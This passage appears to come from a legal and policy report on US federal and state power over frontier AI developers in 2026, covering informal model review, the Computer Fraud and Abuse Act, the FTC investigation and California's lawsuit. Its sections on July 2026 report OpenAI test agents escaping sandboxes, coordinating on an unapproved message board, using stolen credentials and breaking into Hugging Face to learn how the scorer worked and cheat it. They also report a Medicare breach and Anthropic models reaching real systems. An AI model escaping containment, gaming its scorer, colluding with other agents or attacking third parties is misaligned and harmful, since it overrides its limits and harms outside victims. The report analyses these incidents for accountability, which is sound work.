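The think tank argues that Trump has taken control of the three things a licensing authority decides: what standards a product must meet, who can have it early, and when the company may sell it. The GPT-5.6 episode supports this for early access and timing. The evidence on standards is weaker, since the order sets a threshold only for reviewing a model and nobody has identified one for approving it. The lack of an approval standard hardly helps the administration, because officials who can hold back a model without one have more discretion than an ordinary licensing office.

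A licence also has little effect without a penalty for operating without one. The think tank cites the export controls on Anthropic as such a penalty, calling them an "implicit threat" to every future model. Kessler came close to making that threat explicit in a warning to companies that bypass the voluntary testing.

The think tank then argues that the threat worked, and is "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. This is the weakest step in its argument, because Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models. This earlier work explains why OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6, but not why it gave up its planned open launch.

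The think tank's final objection is that Congress never authorised any of this. That is correct as far as licensing goes, and the order itself disclaims any such authority. The think tank wants Congress to grant the government a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It warns that, under the present secrecy, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, though it does not claim that this has happened.

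People with different politics have reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described in Fortune an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Biden had required developers to report their test results but had not asked them to hold back a launch.

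The White House replies that companies take part by choice and that the order rules out compulsion. OpenAI called its decision voluntary and described the preview as the best route to a wide release. Companies can also benefit from a review, which might reveal a flaw their own testers missed. A government that saw a danger would be expected to mention it.

The reply is right about the law but does not address the pressure on companies to comply when a request comes from officials who can take a product off the market with a letter. A real licensing system would treat companies better in one respect, because a company that is refused a licence can usually demand reasons and appeal, whereas OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge.

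The White House's defence is also hard to reconcile with Trump's claim, because if companies alone decide on releases, the review gives the government no regulatory power over them. Any power the government has in practice to hold a model back comes from the export controls and other threats behind the review.

### What a developer risks by declining

A developer that declines a review breaks no law and faces no fine under the order. The obvious risk is that it will receive an export-control letter. Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable is the closest example of the possible consequences of refusing, although that dispute concerned a model already on sale. The developer would also lose its say in which partners get the model early, and might lose cautious customers to a reviewed competitor. These risks are serious for a company with users around the world and federal contracts, but slight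 for a company with neither. According to Semafor, some in the industry also feared that companies the White House had not briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

Voluntary testing can also stop when a company changes its mind. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get access to new models from the two companies, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. Anthropic later gave the institute access again, and in December the institute published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

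Trump or a later president could end the American scheme by revoking the order, as Trump did with Biden's. Trump could also rewrite the framework without the public learning of it. A president who abolished the review could still use the export-control law, the main means of putting pressure on developers. By early December 2026 the leading companies had made further voluntary promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Congress had not required review before release by law.

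## Criminal law and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Trump put "CRIMINAL" ahead of "REGULATORY" when he described the government's power over AI companies. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers. A person who did the same on purpose would have committed a federal crime. But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it, and American criminal law mostly punishes people for acts they intend.

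### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was an internal research model it did not intend to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it launched publicly the same week. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the open internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped the sandboxes, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

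The most detailed outside account comes from two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who spent six days at OpenAI studying records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had set up an unapproved message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The research model powered roughly 95 percent of the agents involved.

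The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into by the permitted route, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They also believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their results, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

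OpenAI set the scope of this investigation and excluded its own safeguards and response. The researchers also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to sort through the records. Their findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved but reveal little about what managers knew, which a prosecutor would need to prove.

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that the agents had run commands on 41 "workers" (units of the service that handles Hugging Face's datasets), downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to other parts of the system. They got from the first worker to that wider access in less than 13 hours. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced a breach. On 20 July it realised that its agents were probably responsible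 and told Hugging Face. It informed the public the next day.

### Earlier warnings and other incidents

OpenAI also admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its report describes several:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were probing OpenAI's research network during a test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
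- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. They took it offline and spent two days closing the gaps they had found.
- On 7 July, the cyber tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), agents had hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. OpenAI acknowledges that agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials that month, but says it has no evidence linking its agents' activity there on 26 May to the July attack.

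The New York Times reported on 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Business Standard carried the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

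An OpenAI agent had already breached another system in June, before the July attack. It broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

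### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, section 1030 of title 18. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that experts and policymakers wanted AI companies to face consequences for such attacks, but that existing law might not provide a clear-cut answer. Four of the Act's offences could plausibly apply to a break-in like this one.

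| Offence | What the accused must have intended | Harm required | Longest sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | To access the computer without authorisation | None beyond obtaining the information | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases, such as hacking for profit |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | To cause damage, by knowingly sending code or commands | Damage | Usually 10 years if the harm passes a threshold, otherwise 1 |
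| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | To access the computer without authorisation | Damage that the accused caused recklessly | 5 years if the harm passes a threshold, otherwise 1 |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | To access the computer without authorisation | Damage and financial loss, even if accidental | 1 year |

*Access* is easy to show, because agents running on OpenAI's systems entered Hugging Face's computers, and a person can access a computer through a program. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-spreading program entered thousands of machines. The Act covers any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce, including some abroad, so it might cover the Medicare portal too.

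*Lack of authorisation* is also fairly clear. Access is unauthorised if the computer's owner has not permitted it, and Hugging Face had not. Some of the agents used credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online, but finding someone's password is not permission to use it. Under the same rule, OpenAI committed no offence against itself when its agents attacked its own network.

*Damage* means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying files may not qualify, but running unauthorised commands on a company's servers and changing their set-up probably does. Longer sentences are available if the damage affected ten computers within a year or if victims lost $5,000, which can include the cost of investigating and repairing the breach. Hugging Face's response very likely cost more than that. A prosecutor could also charge the information offence, which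 requires no damage.

The case against OpenAI fails on *intent*. Three of the four offences require somebody to have accessed the computer intentionally, and the other requires somebody to have intended the damage. Recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, is enough only for the damage in the third offence. A manager who recklessly deploys agents, without intending them to enter anyone's computer, has not committed any of these crimes.

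In Morris, the defendant had not meant to cause harm and had misjudged how fast his program would spread, but the court held that the law required only that he intend the access. He had written the program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, had put its agents in a sandbox to keep them out of such computers and had told them to attack only the assigned target.

### How a company acquires criminal intent

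The Act applies to companies as well as individuals. A company has no mind, so American courts attribute its employees' intent to it. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company has been liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. It can be guilty even if it forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local business association. The agent had disobeyed the manager's instructions, but the court upheld the company's conviction.

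If 700 human employees had attacked Hugging Face during a work assignment, prosecutors would have a strong case against OpenAI. The employees would have known that Hugging Face had not authorised their access, and their intent would count as the company's. OpenAI could still argue that employees who cheat on its test are not acting for its benefit.

This rule does not fit AI agents, because in law an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, and software cannot agree in that sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to commit a crime, so a manager who ordered agents to steal from a rival's servers would be guilty of the theft. The manager would have to have the criminal intent, however.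 The records of the July attack contain reasoning by hundreds of agents about what they were doing, including that it was wrong, but none of it counts as criminal intent.

A prosecutor could ask a court to extend the rule to AI agents. The argument has some force, because the rule exists to stop companies from profiting from others' actions while disclaiming responsibility for them, and agents now do work that employees used to do. But judges normally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The extension would also make a developer guilty of a deliberate crime whenever its model attacked someone, however carefully the company had acted. A civil court can extend liability further without convicting anyone of a crime. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that asserts "OpenAI is responsible for the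 conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

Prosecutors might instead try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. At OpenAI, one team had seen agents on the internet in May, the on-call staff knew about the probing in June, and the executives had the emails. Together, they knew a good deal about the weak containment, but that knowledge does not amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face. Later courts have been wary of finding criminal intent by combining the states of mind of several people who each lacked it.

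Australian law is less tied to individuals, because the federal Criminal Code lets a court attribute intention or recklessness to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. The executives' reported reply about release dates could therefore be important evidence. But under the Code, an "employee, agent or officer" must still have carried out the physical act, so prosecutors in the Medicare case would also have to persuade a court that software can be an agent.

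### Does a warning to managers make the difference?

Suppose first that nobody warned the managers. They believe the sandbox works, their security staff agree, and the agents escape through a flaw no one knew about. The managers did not intend any access or consciously risk it. At worst they were negligent in not checking the sandbox more carefully, and the Act does not make negligence a crime. The victim could sue, but prosecutors could not charge anyone with hacking.

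Suppose the managers had received the emails described by The New York Times, warning that no one was properly watching the models, and had carried on to meet a release date. Many people would call that reckless. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, used the word for the decisions of OpenAI's leadership when he opened an inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The emails would help a victim who sued for negligence. But a criminal charge would still lack proof of intent, because a warning about poor monitoring does not show that the executives meant the agents to enter another company's computers.

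Prosecutors who cannot prove that managers knew about a break-in may be able to rely on the doctrine of wilful blindness. Courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Managers who suspected that agents were breaking into outside systems, and told staff not to look, could not use their ignorance as a defence. But a jury would need evidence that managers deliberately avoided the truth, which is different from refusing to pay for better monitoring because of a deadline.

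A much more specific warning could support a charge. Suppose a manager had read on 6 July that agents had been entering Hugging Face with other people's credentials and would certainly do so again when testing resumed, and had replied that testing should resume anyway. Criminal law often treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain. The manager would have been acting for the company, so the intent would count as the company's.

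No such message has become public. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found on 5 and 6 July, which suggests it was trying to keep its agents contained. Restarting the tests a day later may have been a mistake, but a bad decision about safety is not in itself a federal crime.

In other industries, companies and their executives can be convicted of crimes they did not intend. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP pleaded guilty in 2012 to crimes that included negligently polluting the sea and agreed to pay $4 billion. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, although he had not intended the violation. Both cases depended on statutes that impose a duty of care and make its breach a crime. Congress has passed no such law for frontier AI developers, and prosecutors cannot create one.

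### The order to prosecutors

Five weeks before the attack, Trump signed his June 2026 order, which includes an instruction to prioritise computer-crime cases involving AI. Section 4, as printed in the Federal Register, names three existing laws, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and applies them to "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer".

The section's heading, "Protection Against Criminal Actors", describes a gang that uses agents to steal passwords better than it describes a developer, but the text does not exempt developers. It mentions people "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", and OpenAI was using its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so a prosecutor could argue that the section includes a company running a test. But someone who "utilizes AI to" break into a computer presumably intends the break-in, and an executive order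 cannot remove the statute's intent requirement.

### What the Justice Department has done

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, or charged anyone, over the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach or the other incidents. The department had announced nothing in the more than four months since OpenAI admitted that its agents were involved. An investigation may still exist, because the department usually refuses to confirm investigations and grand juries work in secret.

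Other authorities acted sooner. By 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, but under consumer protection law, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Delaware's Department of Justice, which is a state agency and not the federal Justice Department, also sent a subpoena, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI under consumer law, and California filed a civil lawsuit on 16 November, which OpenAI said appeared to single it out, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

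The criminal half of Trump's claim therefore relies on a power that federal prosecutors had not visibly used in the most obvious case for it. They may have had a good reason, since the public evidence does not show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. But most accidents with AI agents would also lack evidence of intent, which weakens Trump's claim.

### Deterrence before and after an attack

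Criminal law can still make developers more careful, because executives can be sent to prison, while a company can pass a fine on to its shareholders. Executives can also be prosecuted for what they do after an incident. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony by hiding a data breach. He received probation, but the case gave other security chiefs a reason to report breaches. Misleading investors about safety, or destroying records after a subpoena, could also lead to charges, and prosecutors would not have to show that software can form an intent.

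The threat of prosecution should also grow as incidents accumulate. Before July, executives could plausibly say they had not imagined hundreds of agents organising an attack. OpenAI has since published an account of one, so executives at every other developer know it can happen. A manager who ignores a specific warning in 2027 will find it harder to plead ignorance.

An investigation can be useful even without a conviction. A grand jury can compel executives to hand over emails and testify, whereas the METR and Redwood researchers saw what OpenAI agreed to show them. Prosecutors can also defer charges against a company that accepts reforms, sometimes including an outside monitor. Such a monitor is the closest thing in criminal law to the embedded evaluators Amodei wants, but a company has little reason to accept one unless the charge is credible.

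The main objection to relying on prosecution is that it comes too late. The agents had administrator-level access to several parts of Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours, and OpenAI discovered its role a week after they had finished. A trial would take place years later. That delay is tolerable when the victim can repair its servers, but not for the botnet that Amodei fears, and even less for the catastrophe that Coxon and Hubinger described. The Act does punish attempts, but an attempt also requires intent. Training a dangerous model without adequate containment is not an attempt to hack anyone, so the hypothetical Northgate would not be liable under the Act before its model was used in an attack, and might not be liable even then.

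The penalties are also small for a company of OpenAI's size, and would almost certainly cost it less than the bad publicity did. The maximum fine for a company convicted of a federal felony is normally $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is greater. Amodei said the July attack did very little economic damage, so twice the loss would not be a large sum.

A law that depends on what managers knew can also encourage them to know less. An executive who receives a written warning is easier to prosecute than one who never asked for it, and a company that invites outside investigators creates evidence against itself. Wijk and colleagues raised a similar concern, writing that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced some of what they wrote and redacted. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly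 solves the problem, because it covers people who avoid confirming a suspicion but not companies that never set up the monitoring that would have raised one.

The attorney general, whom the president can fire, decides whether to prosecute. A judge and jury would test any charges, but no court can order the Justice Department to bring them. Federal crimes usually have a five-year time limit, so prosecutors have until July 2031, after Trump's term ends, to charge anyone over the attack on Hugging Face.

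## The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 the FTC was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI under consumer law, which lets it act against a company that misled its customers even by honest mistake. The FTC does not need the proof of intent that makes the Hugging Face attack so hard to prosecute. The investigation was an ordinary use of regulatory power, in which the agency applied an old statute without an emergency or a surprise letter from a cabinet secretary.

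### From a quiet start to demands for testimony

The FTC began the investigation in the summer without announcing it. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed it on 30 September, after the New York Post broke the story. The investigation began before 21 July, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the admission cannot have prompted it. It was also under way when Trump wrote on 14 September that the government "already" had regulatory power.

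The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, shares Vance's suspicion of the companies' motives. According to Walker, he has said that AI firms are trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. He has also said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. The two views are compatible, and distrusting the companies gives a regulator more reason to ask for their records.

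On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. That combination suggests the agency meant to compare what the companies told the public with what their own staff knew. National Law Review had warned AI companies in July that regulators would do this. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that a spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to say more about the inquiry.

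The FTC went further on 26 October and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but a spokesperson would not name the companies.

OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic responded most fully in the prospectus for its planned share sale, where it told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. It also warned that its views on safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

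Curi thought the administration's focus on Anthropic during the investigation appeared to confirm that warning. The evidence for this is thin, because OpenAI had received the same kind of document demand and executives at other companies also had to testify. But the FTC chose to confirm only Anthropic's name, and did so on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors, when the news could hurt it most.

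### What Section 5 forbids

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. The two words have separate legal tests.

A practice is deceptive if a company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and that is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to find a customer who was misled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in comments to the agency.

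Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, describes several finer points of the law in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). The law presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. A company's motive is irrelevant. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim, so a company can break the law by making one it never checked. But the law does not cover puffery, meaning vague boasts that no sensible person takes literally.

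Unfairness does not depend on what the company said. Under the definition Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, the FTC must show that a practice:

1. causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
2. causes an injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid;
3. does more harm than any benefit it brings to consumers or competition.

### What the FTC can compel

The 50-page documents were civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. The FTC can use one to require documents, written answers and sworn testimony before accusing anyone of wrongdoing. A company that objects can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and the company faces a penalty only if it disobeys the judge's order.

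The FTC has asked specifically about safeguards, and neither company can leave them out of its response. This is an advantage over the METR and Redwood investigation, whose scope OpenAI set.

### What follows a first violation

The FTC has much more power to investigate companies than to punish them. It normally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

| Route | When the FTC can use it | Money |
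|---|---|---|
| Order to stop, section 5(b) | After a hearing inside the agency, or by settlement | None unless the company agrees to pay |
| Court injunction, section 13(b) | A company is breaking the law or is about to | None |
| Consumer redress, section 19 | After a final order, if a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds and damages, but no punitive sum |
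| Civil penalty, sections 5(l) and 5(m) | A company breaches an existing order, or knowingly breaks an FTC rule or repeats a practice the agency has condemned in a contested case | Up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate |

For decades the FTC used injunction cases to recover money as well. The Supreme Court ended that in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which held that section 13(b) allows only injunctions.

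A company's first FTC order matters mainly because it makes the next violation expensive. Facebook paid nothing when it settled privacy charges with the FTC in 2012, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaching that settlement.

A first FTC order can still be intrusive. The photo app Everalbum agreed in 2021 to delete the facial-recognition models it had built with users' pictures, and other companies have accepted years of outside audits. A settlement that required regular audits of a developer's safeguards would give the government some of what Amodei wants from embedded evaluators.

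The terms of an FTC order have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order telling the medical laboratory LabMD to run a reasonable data-security programme, because the order set no enforceable standard. An order to "contain agents adequately" might fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to spell out the measures, such as testing a sandbox for internet access before each evaluation, and it has little experience of writing rules for AI laboratories.

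### A secure, isolated environment

Suppose a company called Calder sells coding agents to the public, and its website says they "run in a secure, isolated environment". An engineer leaves an internet connection open. The agents get out, find a password and enter another company's server.

The deception case is straightforward. "Isolated" is a factual claim, and it was false, though "secure" on its own might pass as puffery. A reasonable customer would take "isolated" to mean that the agents could not reach other people's computers. The claim is express and concerns safety, so the law presumes that it mattered to buyers. The engineer's mistake is no defence. If Calder never tested the isolation, the FTC could have brought the case before anything escaped, because the company would have had no reasonable basis for its promise.

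Unfairness is harder to prove because the FTC must show a substantial injury. The owners of the server had no dealings with Calder, so they could not have avoided the harm. Closing the connection would have taken almost no effort, and leaving it open benefited nobody. The injury was plainly substantial if the agents copied the bank details of 50,000 people. If they only looked at one person's file, the FTC would have to argue that the lapse was likely to cause a more serious injury.

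Anthropic has disclosed a similar incident. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. This happened because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. One model used a stored password to take administrator control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected, and it suspended some of its pre-release cyber tests.

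The legal position differs from Calder's because Anthropic's models escaped from a test, not from a product sold to customers. To prove deception, the FTC would need a public statement about how the company contains its models, and would have to persuade a judge that consumers cared about it when choosing a chatbot. The FTC may have demanded marketing materials to look for such a statement. By the end of October, it had not publicly accused either company of a violation.

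### A danger truthfully described

Now suppose that Calder's website says: "Our agents sometimes escape and attack other computers. We do not know how to prevent this." The agents are just as dangerous, but there is no longer a deception case. As Sayyed explains, a company is liable for the gap between its claims and its product, not for how it designed the product. It can close that gap by making the product safer or, more cheaply, by rewriting the website.

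Frontier developers already describe some of the dangers of their technology openly. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A warning to investors would not excuse a misleading advertisement, because the FTC expects disclosures to appear where consumers will notice them. But it would be hard to accuse a company of hiding a risk of extinction that it has published.

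The FTC would then have to rely on unfairness, which it has used against badly run technology before. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. In that case, the FTC could point to customers whom staff had followed or searched. For a catastrophe that has not happened, it would need to prove that the injury was "likely". Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent over a decade would probably not satisfy a judge, even though a risk of that size can be worth enormous effort to prevent.

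A law against false claims can also discourage developers from making useful claims, because a detailed account of a developer's containment gives the FTC statements to check. A developer that publishes nothing gives the FTC very little to check, and the hypothetical Northgate would give it nothing.

### The order the FTC withdrew

The FTC has itself narrowed how it applies its unfairness authority to AI. In September 2024, under President Biden, it filed a complaint against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. The agency argued that users could fill the internet with fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented.

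On 22 December 2025 the commission, now under his leadership, set the order aside. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reported that this was the agency's first step under Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed it to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. In the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, the agency's head of consumer protection, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

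Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) concluded that the FTC would now want evidence of consumer harm before calling an AI product unfair. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) similarly concluded that theories based mainly on speculative misuse were no longer viable.

Mufarrige's objection is reasonable for a writing tool, since almost any product can help someone lie. Applied to frontier models, it would exclude the cases that worry people most, such as a model that could help a stranger build a weapon, because that too is a technology that "potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The escapes of 2026 are easier to pursue because they happened and didn't require anyone to misuse a model.

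### The policy statement of July 2026

On 1 July, while its investigation was getting started, the FTC published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), carrying out an instruction in Trump's executive order of December 2025. The statement's theory of how AI companies deceive consumers concerned politics more than safety.

The argument is that AI companies' advertising has led people to expect the most accurate answer a system can give. A company therefore misleads people if it secretly trains its model to prefer some other goal, such as correcting what its staff regard as historical injustices. Ordinary errors, or "hallucinations", do not count as misleading people, because they come from the limits of the technology. According to a summary by PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, a company can pursue other goals if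 it says so prominently and keeps saying so.

The statement also criticizes Colorado's AI law, which it says could push companies to distort accurate answers to avoid liability for discrimination. It argues that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict with Section 5. The statement is a proposal and would not be binding even in final form, so this argument would have no force unless a court accepted it.

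Sayyed agrees that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5 but thinks the statement goes well beyond it. He considers slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" puffery and says the FTC offers no survey showing that consumers take them as promises about training. He also finds the examples one-sided because they concern left-wing goals, while a footnote exempts refusals made for cybersecurity, even though those refusals also steer users away from what they wanted. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) urged the agency to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough, and that it could use such a vague standard to informally pressure developers.

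The theory would do little about the dangers that Coxon and Hubinger described, because it covers goals that a developer chose and concealed. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not choose and may not know about, which looks more like the technical failure that the statement excuses. The proposal might help if a developer discovered such goals and kept advertising the model as a faithful assistant.

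### Does the investigation bear Trump out?

The investigation supports Trump's claim on several points. The FTC needed no new law to open an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI, demand their internal records and question their executives under oath. It does not have to prove intent, and it can challenge an unfounded safety claim before anyone is hurt. Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that it might have to redesign its models shows that the company takes the FTC's power seriously, although prospectuses routinely include unlikely risks.

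The opposing view is that Congress wrote the Act to protect buyers from sellers, while a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing and read no advertisement. Deception law covers whether the developer described the danger honestly. The agency could use unfairness law to challenge the decision to run the risk at all, which matters more, but it would have to show that the harm was likely, and it has disowned one case for being too speculative. Even if it won, the usual result would be an order to behave better in future. Such an order is a sensible response to a misleading advertisement and might be enough for a badly run test that did little damage, but it would not be enough for the botnet Amodei fears.

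On this evidence, the FTC is better at investigating frontier developers than at regulating them. Its best contribution may be to find out what happened in the summer's incidents and publish the findings, so that Congress and other authorities could use them.

Very few people decide whether the commission does so. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and the commission approved the July proposal by two votes to none. Curi reports that Ferguson also co-chairs the president's task force on AI. A company can fight an FTC order in court, but if the commission closes the investigation and keeps the documents confidential, nobody can make it continue.

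## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the state safety laws

A president cannot start or stop a state's lawsuit. On 16 November 2026 California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. California, New York and Illinois have also passed safety laws specifically for frontier developers, which Congress has not done. These state powers cover some of what federal law leaves out, but the Trump administration has spent the past year trying to curb state AI laws.

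### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI's non-profit foundation and the company it controls. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed the safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company meanwhile assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

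The complaint also reveals that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, the company had publicly disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the 80 may have been trivial. Even so, a state official with subpoena power learned of far more incidents than the public had.

Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. In its complaint, the state alleges that the company replied with little beyond blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

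### Two old laws

The complaint's first page cites two California laws, neither written for AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone meant to deceive. Section 5 of the FTC Act sets a similar standard, but California, unlike the FTC, can seek a civil penalty for a first violation.

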